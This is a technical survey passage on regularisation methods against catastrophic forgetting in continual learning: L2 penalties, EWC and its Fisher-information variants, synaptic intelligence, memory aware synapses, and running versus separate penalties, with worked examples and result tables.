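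Weight decay can make forgetting worse. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), adding it while fine-tuning an image-reconstruction network increased forgetting. Adding it only during the initial training did not significantly reduce forgetting, and at higher strengths it made the network worse at reconstructing images to begin with.

Papers use the names of these penalties inconsistently. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*, present an "L2" method against forgetting whose formula penalises distance from zero. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses "regenerative regularization", the term from the L2 Init paper, for a penalty toward any reference model. Readers can check the formula for the anchor and the code for a setting named "weight decay", which normally means a pull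 toward zero. That pull can also be combined with one toward the old weights. Smith and colleagues kept a weight decay of 0.0002 in their image experiments, including those with an L2 penalty toward the old weights.

### Starting from a pretrained network

The L2 penalty works best when the old weights are a good starting point for the new task. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine tested this by fine-tuning large pretrained image classifiers on small datasets. They called their method L2-SP, for "starting point", and compared it with ordinary weight decay. The new head had no pretrained values, so they penalised its distance from zero. After fine-tuning, they put the original head back to measure how much accuracy the network had lost on its original task.

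| New task | Accuracy (%), weight decay | Accuracy (%), L2-SP | Loss on original task (points), weight decay | Loss on original task (points), L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP improved performance on both the new task and the old one, so protecting the old task did not impair learning here. With so few examples, a network can easily overfit, and staying close to useful pretrained features helps prevent this. The gain on the object task shrank from 2.0 to 1.1 points when the number of images per class doubled. But the study covers only one change of task, and its baseline pulled the weights toward zero, so part of L2-SP's advantage may come from removing that pull. Weighting the penalty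 by Fisher information, as EWC does, made no real difference on the new tasks and preserved only another 0.4–0.6 points on the original ones.

Smith and colleagues extended the comparison to sequences of tasks. They trained a classifier on class-incremental split CIFAR-100 without storing old images. All the methods below also used prediction distillation, which trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on the new images. The table gives the final accuracy (%) over all classes.

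| Starting weights | Distillation only | With EWC | With L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.2 | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Pretrained | 26.6 | 31.1 | 35.6 |

When training started from random weights, both penalties reduced forgetting but limited new learning so much that final accuracy fell. Pretraining reversed the ranking. Forgetting under the L2 penalty, measured with task identity known, hardly changed (15.4 points from random weights and 15.0 from pretrained weights), so the improvement came mainly from learning the new tasks better. The pretrained features already suited those tasks, and the weights didn't have to move as far.

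The difference was larger in a second test, in which they trained only part of the attention layers of a pretrained vision transformer. On ten tasks made from 200 classes of drawings, graffiti and other unusual images, the L2 penalty reached 76.1%, EWC 64.7% and joint training 77.1%. Smith and colleagues attribute EWC's lower score to its later start. The L2 penalty can protect the pretrained weights from the first task, whereas their EWC began only with the second, once it had a task from which to estimate importance. The result therefore does not show that weighting all parameters equally is better than weighting them by estimated importance. A fairer test would apply the L2 penalty during the first task and EWC afterwards.

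Two studies from 2026 found less favourable results for language models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. They then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. They anchored the L2 penalty to a copy saved after one pass through the known facts, by which time the model had learned the question format.

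| Method | Old facts kept (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| L2 toward the saved copy | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Distillation from the saved copy | 90.8 | 93.4 |

The L2 penalty did not harm new learning, but it prevented little forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues set its strength by matching its gradient in size to the distillation gradient. A stronger penalty might therefore have kept more of the old facts, though the model would probably have learned the new ones less well.

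In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on Korean text and found that an L2 penalty toward the original weights reduced forgetting only when it also reduced new learning. They traced much of the forgetting to the output weights of tokens (words or pieces of words) that rarely occur in the Korean text. Slowing updates to the output layer alone mainly affected those weights, and it removed 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing new learning. As in the two-weight example, the uniform penalty also restrained weights that could have moved with little harm to the old task.

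## Elastic weight consolidation: protecting weights by their importance

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps the quadratic form of the L2 penalty but gives each weight its own strength. Training on task B minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is again the anchor and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, an estimate of how much task A would suffer if that weight changed. If every Fᵢ equals 1, this is the L2 penalty with c = λ. Any advantage of EWC over the L2 penalty therefore depends on how good the importance estimates are.

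### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from probability theory. They treat the weights as unknown and ask how probable each setting is, given the data. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative log-probability of the correct labels, so a low loss means that the weights make the data probable. If the data consist of two independent parts, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

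log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is −L_B(w), and the last does not depend on the weights. Task A therefore affects training on B only through log p(w | A), the posterior after task A. With the exact posterior, training on B would have the same optimum as joint training. But the posterior of a neural network has no usable formula, so EWC makes three approximations.

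The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the old weights w*. The negative log density of this Gaussian is ½ (w − w*)ᵀ P (w − w*) plus a constant, where the precision matrix P has large diagonal entries for weights that task A's data determine precisely. The approximation uses only the curvature of task A's loss at w*, so it does not capture how the loss behaves further away, including any other good solutions there. It also assumes that training on task A reached a minimum.

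The exact precision is the Hessian. EWC instead uses the Fisher information, which requires only first derivatives and never gives a weight negative importance. The two agree when the network's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of the labels, so using the Fisher information ignores any mismatch between the predictions and that distribution.

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, one number per weight. It therefore ignores all interactions between weights, including cases where a change in one weight could offset a change in another.

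If both tasks have the same number of examples and all losses are averages, the derivation gives λ = 1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead tune λ to balance the old task against the new one. Ritter, Botev and Barber point out in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) that a best λ far from 1 is a sign that the Gaussian fits the posterior poorly.

Using only the diagonal can keep EWC from finding a solution to both tasks. In the earlier network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, suppose training on task A, with loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², has left both weights at 0.5, and task B's loss is (w₁ − 1)². Task A's curvature is 2 for each weight, so the diagonal penalty with λ = 1 is (w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)². Training on task B moves w₁ to 0.75 but leaves w₂ at 0.5, because task B's loss doesn't depend on w₂. Each task ends with a loss of 0.0625. With the full matrix,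 the penalty would be (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and training would reach w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which solves both tasks. The diagonal version can't reach that solution with any value of λ, because w₂ always stays at 0.5.

### The algorithm and its cost

1. Train on task A and save a copy of the weights as anchors.
2. While task A's data are still available, compute the gradient of the log-probability of a label for individual examples. Square each weight's gradient and average the squares to get Fᵢ.
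3. Train on task B from the saved weights with the penalty added, which contributes λFᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*) to the gradient of weight i. As with the L2 penalty, leave out any new head.
4. After task B, compute the Fisher information on its data and combine it with the old penalty before the next task.

For two tasks, EWC needs three numbers per weight during training: its current value, its anchor and its importance. A network of 10 million weights, stored at four bytes each, takes up 40 MB, and EWC adds 80 MB. The trained network can run without the anchors and importances. Computing the Fisher diagonal takes time proportional to the number of weights and the number of examples, and the penalty adds little time to each training step.

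As with a strong L2 penalty, training can become unstable when the product of λ and importance is large. In EWC, the weight with the highest importance limits the step size. In one experiment, Ritter and colleagues lowered the initial learning rate for the second task according to λ to keep training from diverging.

### The two-weight example with importances

In the example used for the L2 penalty, task A's curvatures are 10 and 0.1. Task B has a curvature of 1 for both weights and pulls them from 0 towards 1. If the importances equal task A's curvatures and λ = 1, the weights end at 1/(1 + 10) = 0.09 and 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91.

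| Method | Weights end at | Loss A | Loss B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.05 | 0.00 | 5.05 |
| Best L2 penalty (c = 5) | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.835 |
| EWC (λ = 1) | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Joint training | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

EWC does better than the best uniform penalty on both tasks. It matches joint training because task A's loss here is exactly quadratic and its weights do not interact, so the penalty reproduces that loss. Task B's loss is still 42% of its original value, but this is because the tasks conflict, and joint training leaves it just as high.

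### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. With fine-tuning, the network forgot the first task, and the L2 penalty made the second harder to learn. With EWC, the network learned the second and third tasks well and still performed well on the first. In a longer sequence of tasks, its error rate grew only modestly. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the main earlier remedy for forgetting, did not scale to that many tasks.

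EWC clearly beat the L2 penalty in the original paper, but later comparisons are mixed. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, repeated the test on ten permuted MNIST tasks and got 88% with the L2 penalty and 97% with EWC. Benzing notes that Hsu and colleagues had found the L2 penalty better in 2018, and suggests that their short training and low learning rate may explain this. In the language-model experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the L2 penalty's best and worst scores across task orders were both higher than EWC's.

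Kirkpatrick and colleagues also examined whether tasks share weights under EWC or each rely on their own. They scaled two tasks' Fisher matrices to the same total and measured their overlap, which is 1 if the scaled matrices are identical and 0 if the tasks depend on entirely different weights. When two tasks differed only in the arrangement of an 8×8 square of pixels, the overlap was high in all layers. When they differed in a 26×26 square, almost the whole image, the overlap was low near the input but still high near the output. This fits the design of the tasks, which arrange the pixels differently but use the same ten labels.

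With natural images, the conflict is mainly in the layers near the output. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks on five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the other five. The layers near the input changed little, and freezing the lowest ones hardly affected accuracy on the second task. Resetting the layers near the output to their values from before the second task restored much of the lost accuracy on the first. Strengthening EWC's penalty made these layers change less. EWC therefore mainly restrained the layers that caused the forgetting, which were also the ones that changed most when the network learned the second task.

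For the Atari test, the agent needed several parts besides the penalty:

- about four times as many weights as the standard agent
- a model that inferred from the screen which game was being played
- separate biases and scaling factors for each game in every layer
- a separate buffer of recent experience for each game, from which the agent kept learning

Kirkpatrick and colleagues recomputed the Fisher information each time the game changed, using 100 small batches of stored experience, and set λ to 400. They began protecting a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it. They repeated the test with ten different sets of ten games and four random seeds for each set.

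Agents with EWC learned to play several games, whereas agents without it never learned more than one. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved the results only modestly, so errors in recognising games were not the main limit. Agents with EWC still performed worse than ten separate agents trained on one game each. The agent's game-specific parts and buffers also reduce forgetting, so the result is not due to EWC alone.

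To test whether poor importance estimates could explain the shortfall, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game, Breakout, and added random noise to its weights. Noise that was larger on weights with low Fisher values lowered the score less than uniform noise, so the Fisher diagonal is a useful guide to which weights matter. But noise restricted to changes that should have no effect according to the Fisher estimate did as much damage as the first kind.

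The estimate thus misses some weights that matter. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero for every example of the old task, the gradients of its incoming weights are zero, and so are their Fisher values. Yet a large enough change to those weights would switch the unit on and alter the outputs. Raising λ does not protect them, because their penalty stays at zero. It only strengthens the penalty on other weights, which makes the new task harder to learn.

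### Choices in computing the Fisher information

The Fisher information of weight i is

Fᵢ = average over old inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x) [∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ]²,

where the sum runs over all possible labels y and p(y | x) is the network's own predicted probability. An exact computation requires one gradient per label for every example. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe their computation in detail, and researchers have since used several shortcuts. They can use a random subset of the examples, or a single label per example. That label can be drawn at random from the network's predictions, which is right on average, or it can be the true label, which gives the "empirical Fisher".

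For example, suppose a weight in a two-class classifier multiplies an input of 2, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The squared gradient is (0.1 × 2)² = 0.04 for the correct label and (0.9 × 2)² = 3.24 for the wrong one. Weighting these by the network's probabilities gives the exact value, 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. Drawing a label from those probabilities gives 0.04 with probability 0.9 and 3.24 with probability 0.1, while using the true label always gives 0.04.

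Another shortcut is to square the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient, which lets positive and negative gradients cancel. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the average of their squares is 9, but the square of their average is 0. Benzing shows that squaring the average gradient of a batch of b examples gives roughly 1/b of the empirical Fisher. This is probably the most common version in published work, because two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, compute importance from batches.

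*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares all these versions on split MNIST and a similar five-task split of CIFAR-10, both with separate heads. The table gives each version's final average accuracy at its best λ, averaged over 30 runs, and its total training time.

| Fisher computation | Split MNIST: accuracy (%) | time (s) | Split CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | time (s) |
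|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, all examples | 99.12 | 121 | 84.91 | 972 |
| All labels, 500 examples | 98.93 | 58 | 84.57 | 668 |
| One sampled label | 99.12 | 101 | 83.77 | 817 |
| True label | 99.12 | 100 | 83.28 | 817 |
| True label, batches of 128 | 99.11 | 58 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No protection | 85.41 | 53 | 69.53 | 627 |

On split CIFAR-10, computing all labels for just 500 examples added 41 seconds to fine-tuning, compared with 345 seconds for the full computation, and lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Van de Ven therefore recommends saving time by using fewer examples rather than approximating the labels. Every version scored far higher than training without EWC, but the exact version's advantage over the true-label version is less certain than it appears in the table. The gap was 1.6 points and the standard errors of the two scores were 0.65 and 0.77, so the gap is only about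 1.6 times its own standard error if the runs were independent.

The clearest difference was in the best λ, which was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one. A λ copied from another paper can therefore make the penalty far too weak or far too strong if the two implementations compute the Fisher information differently. Van de Ven advises researchers to describe how they compute it and to reuse a published λ only when the implementations match.

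EWC can also avoid computing the Fisher information separately. Many optimisers already keep a running average of squared gradients during training, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses that instead. After rescaling, this average worked well as a measure of importance, and penalties based on either measure clearly beat a uniform one.

### Examples the network already fits

The more confident a network becomes on an old example, the less that example contributes to the Fisher information. If the probability of the correct class in the two-class example rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the exact value falls from 0.36 to 0.04 and the true-label value from 0.04 to 0.0004. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) argues that EWC therefore underprotects the weights that produce a network's best predictions. It proposes reversing the sign of the logits, the scores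 that a network converts into probabilities, when computing importance, so that a confident correct prediction has a large gradient.

In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) traces the problem to what the true-label version preserves. That version follows exactly from penalising any first-order change in each old example's loss. When the network fits an example well, the loss is nearly flat, so the example adds little to the penalty, although later training can still change the network enough to forget it. Conversely, examples with corrupted labels have large gradients and can dominate the importances. To correct both problems, Wiest divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output. The table applies each method to the two-class example.

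| Importance from one example | Correct class at 0.9 | Correct class at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| True label | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Reversed logits (Liu and Chang) | 3.24 | 3.92 |
| Normalised true label (Wiest) | 4 | 4 |

On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, graffiti and other unusual images, normalisation raised accuracy by 2.0 points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). Wiest's variants also outperformed logit reversal. The gain over EWC is modest, but it was measured on a held-out test with separately tuned settings, so a better choice of λ does not fully explain it.

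### Synaptic intelligence

Synaptic intelligence (SI) estimates importance while the network is still learning the old task, so it does not need a separate pass over the data. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, credit each weight with its share of the fall in the loss. At every training step, they multiply the weight's gradient gᵢ by its change Δwᵢ and add up the results:

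ωᵢ = −Σ gᵢ Δwᵢ, summed over all steps.

For very small steps with exact gradients, the ωᵢ of all weights add up to the total fall in the loss. At the end of the task, SI divides by the squared distance the weight has moved:

Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / [(wᵢ,end − wᵢ,start)² + ξ],

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty on the next task is λ Σ Ωᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², and the importances of successive tasks add up. An estimate can come out negative, which would reduce the protection of earlier tasks. Implementations therefore usually set negative values to zero, as *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) does.

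If the loss for a weight w is ½ × 10w², moving w from 1 to 0 lowers the loss by 5. Without ξ, Ω is 5/1² = 5, and the penalty with λ = 1 is 5w², the same as the original loss. A weight that starts at 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.05, but dividing by 0.1² again gives 5. With ξ = 0.1, the two values of Ω become about 4.5 and 0.45, so SI underestimates the importance of the weight that moved less. This matters for pretrained networks, where a weight can be important without having moved much during the latest task.

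Zenke and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, with separate heads. On the five later tasks, the network with SI matched or beat fresh networks trained on one task alone. It also beat fine-tuning on every task except the last. They attribute its performance against the fresh networks to reduced overfitting, since each later task had only a tenth as many examples per class as CIFAR-10. Protecting weights can help new learning when data are scarce, as with the L2 penalty on small datasets.

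### Memory aware synapses

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measure how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, rather than how sensitive its loss is. Their method, MAS, sets

Ωᵢ = average over inputs x of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂wᵢ|,

where f(x) is the vector of outputs and ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. Reducing the outputs to a single number means that one gradient per example is enough. MAS needs no labels, so a system can also compute importance from the unlabelled data it meets in use.

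Aljundi and colleagues compared the methods on four pairs of tasks made from photographs of birds, flowers and indoor scenes. They used a pretrained network with separate heads. Averaging their results over the four pairs gives:

| Method | Drop on old task (points) | Accuracy on new task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.6 | 55.4 |
| EWC | 1.2 | 53.4 |
| SI | 1.7 | 53.6 |
| MAS | 0.8 | 53.1 |

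All three penalties prevented most of the forgetting and lowered the score on the new task by about two points. Across the two columns, methods that forgot less also learned less, so the differences between them may partly reflect penalty strength rather than better importance estimates. The researchers adjusted λ for EWC and SI but kept it at 1 for MAS.

In a sequence of eight tasks, they also computed importance from only one kind of flower, as if the others no longer mattered. Accuracy on that flower fell by 2%, compared with 8% for the whole flower dataset, and accuracy on the last task rose from 69% to 84%. Someone who knows which old abilities are still needed can regain a good deal of plasticity by protecting only those.

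MAS can also protect weights that do not matter. Liu and Chang point out that a class with a large negative logit has almost no probability, but the square of its logit still adds a lot to ‖f(x)‖². The weights that produce this logit then receive high importance, which can hinder learning of new tasks. Benzing also notes that adding a constant to all logits changes MAS's importances without changing any prediction. Defining MAS on probabilities instead of logits avoids both problems, and the two versions performed equally well in Benzing's tests.

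### Why the three estimates agree

EWC, SI and MAS often perform similarly despite their different motivations. Benzing argues that this is because SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

SI is linked to the Fisher information through gradient noise. Each training step uses the gradient of a small batch, which equals the full gradient g plus noise σ. SI estimates how much the step helped by multiplying the step by this same noisy gradient. With plain gradient descent, the product is proportional to (g + σ)², which on average exceeds g² by the variance of the noise. This excess was five to six times as large as the part SI is meant to measure, and it amounts to a sum of squared gradients, much like the Fisher information. The Adam optimiser also divides each step by the square root of the average squared gradient, so SI's total is roughly proportional to that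 square root.

For MAS, Benzing assumes that the network is confident, so the most probable class dominates the output. The importance MAS assigns to a weight is then roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the log-probability. If the gradients are mostly noise with a similar distribution for every weight, their average absolute value is proportional to the square root of their average square. The measured correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher information was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on a CIFAR sequence like the one Zenke and colleagues used.

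Benzing tested the argument about SI by separating the two parts of SI's estimate. One version used independent batches for the step and the estimate, which removes the excess, and another kept only the excess.

| Importance | Accuracy (%), permuted MNIST | Accuracy (%), CIFAR | Best strength, permuted MNIST | Best strength, CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| SI, excess removed | 96.3 | 72.5 | 2 | 2 |
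| SI, excess only | 97.2 | 75.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 | 500 | 200 |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Removing the excess made SI worse, and the excess alone worked as well as the full method. SI's performance therefore comes from something other than the credit assignment that motivated it. If SI depends on the excess, larger batches, which contain less noise, should also harm it. With batches of 2,048 examples instead of 256, its accuracy fell to 96.2% on permuted MNIST and 70.0% on CIFAR. An importance measure based directly on squared gradients, with a correction for batch size, kept 97.1% and 74.4%.

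Taking the square root narrows the gap between important and unimportant weights. In the two-weight example, importances of 10 and 0.1 become 3.16 and 0.32, a ratio of 10 instead of 100. With the best λ, about 1.9, the sum of the losses is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the exact curvatures and 0.835 for a uniform penalty. A rough ranking of the weights can therefore give most of the benefit, which may be why such different estimates give similar results.

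### Keeping interactions between weights

All these methods still treat each weight separately. A full precision matrix would require too much memory. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, which has 10,000 weights, the matrix would have 100 million entries. Ritter and colleagues approximate each layer's part of the matrix by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the curvature with respect to its outputs. For this layer, each has 10,000 entries, so the approximation stores 20,000 numbers, twice as many as the diagonal. It keeps interactions between weights in the same layer but ignores those between layers.

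On 50 permuted MNIST tasks, this version kept average accuracy above 90%, close to that of joint training, in a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units each. The diagonal version did worse on both the first and the latest task at every λ shown. Ritter and colleagues then trained a network on five image datasets in the order listed in the table, with a separate head for each. The table gives accuracy (%) at the end of the sequence.

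| Dataset | SI | EWC, diagonal | EWC, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.3 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| notMNIST (letters) | 79.1 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 84.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 77.4 | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Average | 77.2 | 83.0 | 85.3 |

The Kronecker-factored version hardly improved retention of the first three tasks, which the diagonal version already retained well. It did better on the last two tasks, by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10. No task followed CIFAR-10, so that difference comes entirely from learning the new task better. Part of EWC's loss of plasticity therefore comes from the diagonal approximation, which penalizes combined weight changes that would do little harm to the old tasks. SI learned CIFAR-10 almost as well as the Kronecker-factored version, but it forgot far more of the first three tasks.

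For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces EWC's diagonal Fisher matrix with a rank-1 matrix, built from a single vector. The penalty then resists movement only along that vector, so the weights can move freely in any direction perpendicular to it.

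## Keeping penalties workable over a long sequence

With two tasks, EWC needs only one penalty and one anchor. When training on a third task, it has two old tasks to protect. A practitioner can keep a separate penalty for each old task, anchored at the weights reached after that task, or use one running penalty that adds up each weight's importance across all old tasks and pulls toward the weights reached after the most recent one.

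### Separate anchors or one running penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a new penalty after each task and kept the earlier ones. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts early tasks twice. Training on task B already penalizes moving away from task A's weights, so the resulting weights are a compromise between the two tasks. A penalty for moving away from these new weights therefore protects both tasks, and keeping the original penalty for task A protects A a second time.

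Huszár reaches the alternative by repeating the Laplace approximation. After task B, the quantity to approximate is task B's loss plus the penalty for A. Its minimum is at w_B, the weights just found, and its curvature there is the sum of the two tasks' importances. The penalty for task C is therefore

½ Σ (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i)(wᵢ − w_B,i)².

An example with one weight shows how a running penalty differs from separate penalties. Suppose three tasks each have the loss ½(w − b)², with optima b at 0, 2 and 6, and λ = 1. Training on task A ends at w = 0. On task B, the loss and the penalty anchored at 0 have equal strength, so training ends halfway between their minima, at w = 1. On task C, the running penalty has an importance of 2 and its anchor at 1, so training ends at w = (6 + 2 × 1)/3 ≈ 2.67. With separate penalties anchored at 0 and 1, it ends at w = (6 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 2.33.

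| Method | Final weight | Loss A | Loss B | Loss C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 6.00 | 18.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 26.00 |
| Separate anchors | 2.33 | 2.72 | 0.06 | 6.72 | 9.50 |
| Running penalty | 2.67 | 3.56 | 0.22 | 5.56 | 9.33 |
| Joint training | 2.67 | 3.56 | 0.22 | 5.56 | 9.33 |

The running penalty reaches the joint optimum, the plain average of 0, 2 and 6. Separate anchors produce a weighted average, with weights of one half for task A, one sixth for task B and one third for task C. In this model, the first task's weight stays at one half however many tasks follow. After ten tasks, separate anchors give the first task 50% of the weight, the second 17%, the ninth 1% and the tenth 10%, whereas the running penalty gives each task 10%.

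The sum of several quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty, so the number of penalties is not the real issue. The two separate penalties in the example are equivalent to one with an importance of 2 and an anchor at 0.5. The running penalty has the same importance, but its anchor is at 1. Either version can therefore be stored as two numbers per weight, but code that keeps the penalties separate stores two per weight for each old task. For a network of 10 million weights and 50 old tasks, separate penalties take 4 GB instead of 80 MB.

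If each penalty has its own strength, setting task A's to 0 and task B's to 2 turns the separate penalties into the running penalty. Huszár points out that an automatic search for these strengths may correct for the order of the tasks without anyone noticing the bias.

In a reply published in 2018, Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted that the two forms differ from the third task on, but defended the original as empirically valid. Huszár's argument depends on training reaching an optimum on each task and on the quadratic penalty describing the old tasks well, conditions that real training may not meet. If the penalty is inaccurate, training on task B can worsen performance on task A, and a running penalty then takes the resulting weights as its new anchor. A separate anchor at task A's original weights would still pull the network back toward those weights.

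Schwarz and colleagues compared separate anchors with a running penalty on five permuted MNIST tasks. They used a very small network and deliberately left the settings untuned to imitate problems that are too hard to solve fully. With 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, separate anchors gave higher accuracy on all five tasks. With 10,000 steps, separate anchors made the most recent tasks harder to retain by holding on to the earliest weights, but the running penalty retained the older tasks poorly.

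In a longer test with tuned strengths, on 50 permuted MNIST tasks, Ritter and colleagues found that the running penalty kept average accuracy higher throughout the sequence, especially with a diagonal Fisher matrix. Replacing the diagonal with the Kronecker-factored matrix made a larger difference than the choice of anchor. Recomputing every old task's importance at the latest weights, which requires the old data, hardly changed accuracy, so the old importances had not gone badly out of date in that test.

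For a long sequence, the running penalty is the better default if training on each task nearly converges. Separate anchors are worth trying when training is short or the first task matters most.

Separate penalties also let a system replace its record of an old task when that task's data return. Huszár shows how to avoid the bias by correcting each anchor for what earlier penalties contributed. In the example, the weight after task B is 1 and the total importance is 2. Subtracting task A's share gives a corrected anchor for B of (2 × 1 − 1 × 0)/1 = 2, which is task B's own optimum. With anchors at 0 and 2, the separate penalties also reach 2.67 on task C. If task B's data return, the system can drop B's penalty and train on B as if for the first time.

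### Why later tasks move the weights less

The same model shows what happens to plasticity as tasks accumulate. Before task t, the running penalty has an importance of t − 1 and its anchor at the previous weight. Training therefore ends at

w_t = [b_t + (t − 1) w_{t−1}] / t = w_{t−1} + (b_t − w_{t−1}) / t.

On task t, the weight moves only 1/t of the way toward the new task's optimum. In the example, it moved half of the way from 0 to 2, then a third of the way from 1 to 6. On the tenth task, it would move a tenth of the way, leaving 81% of the task's initial loss. On the hundredth, it would move a hundredth of the way, leaving 98%.

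Joint training would compromise between tasks in exactly the same way. Its solution is the average of all the optima, and adding one value to an average of t − 1 others moves it by 1/t of the difference between the new value and the old average. When tasks need different values of the same weight, each new task therefore shifts that weight less in a network that treats them all equally. This conflict makes some rigidity unavoidable, whichever penalty is used.

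Rigidity is a fault of the method only when it exceeds that of joint training. One source of excess rigidity is a λ that is too large. With a penalty strength of λ, the weight moves 1/(1 + λ(t − 1)) of the way to the new task's optimum on task t, so at λ = 10 it moves 1.1% of the way on the tenth task, compared with 10% under joint training. Another source is the diagonal approximation.

The 1/t rule also applies only to weights that all the old tasks depend on. A weight that none of them depends on can still move freely on the hundredth task. Ritter and colleagues expected their penalty to leave enough freedom because the loss of a neural network is nearly flat in most directions. Adding new units provides more free weights, which is one way to counter the decline.

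To measure how much rigidity is excessive, an evaluator can compare accuracy on the newest task with that of a network trained jointly on all the tasks. In the test with 50 permuted MNIST tasks, the jointly trained network still averaged over 90%, so one network could learn all the tasks well. The diagonal version's larger shortfall was therefore mostly due to the method. If a small network also does badly under joint training, the method is not the main cause, and lowering λ would only shift the losses to the old tasks.

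### Letting old importance fade

Online EWC, which Schwarz and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a running penalty with a decay factor γ between 0 and 1. Before each new task, the accumulated importance F* shrinks by this factor, and after training the new task's Fisher information joins it:

penalty on task t = (λ/2) Σ γF*_{t−1,i} (wᵢ − w_{t−1,i})²

F*_{t,i} = γF*_{t−1,i} + F_{t,i}.

With γ = 1, this is the plain running penalty. With a smaller γ, the total levels off. If every task contributes an importance of 1, F* approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95. In the one-weight model with λ = 1, the weight then always moves at least 1 − γ of the way toward the new optimum, or 5% here, so plasticity no longer declines toward zero.

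The oldest tasks lose the most protection. At γ = 0.95, a task's importance halves about every 14 tasks, and by the fiftieth task the first has only 8% of its original importance. With the optima of 0, 2 and 6 and a γ of 0.5, the weight ends at 4, compared with 2.67 without decay. Task C's loss drops from 5.56 to 2, but task A's rises from 3.56 to 8, and the sum of all three rises from 9.33 to 12.

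Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's Fisher information to the same overall size before adding it. In reinforcement learning, an agent that has become nearly deterministic on one game has much larger Fisher values there, and without rescaling that game would dominate the total. Rescaling treats all tasks as equally important. Huszár's derivation would instead multiply each task's average Fisher information by its number of training examples, so a task with ten times as much data would get ten times the protection.

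The method requires a signal when a task ends but not the task's identity, which helps when tasks return unannounced. Repeated tasks can also make a lower γ worthwhile, because each return lets the network relearn what it has lost. In the Atari experiments, where the agent visited each game five times, Schwarz and colleagues found that allowing more forgetting could improve overall performance.

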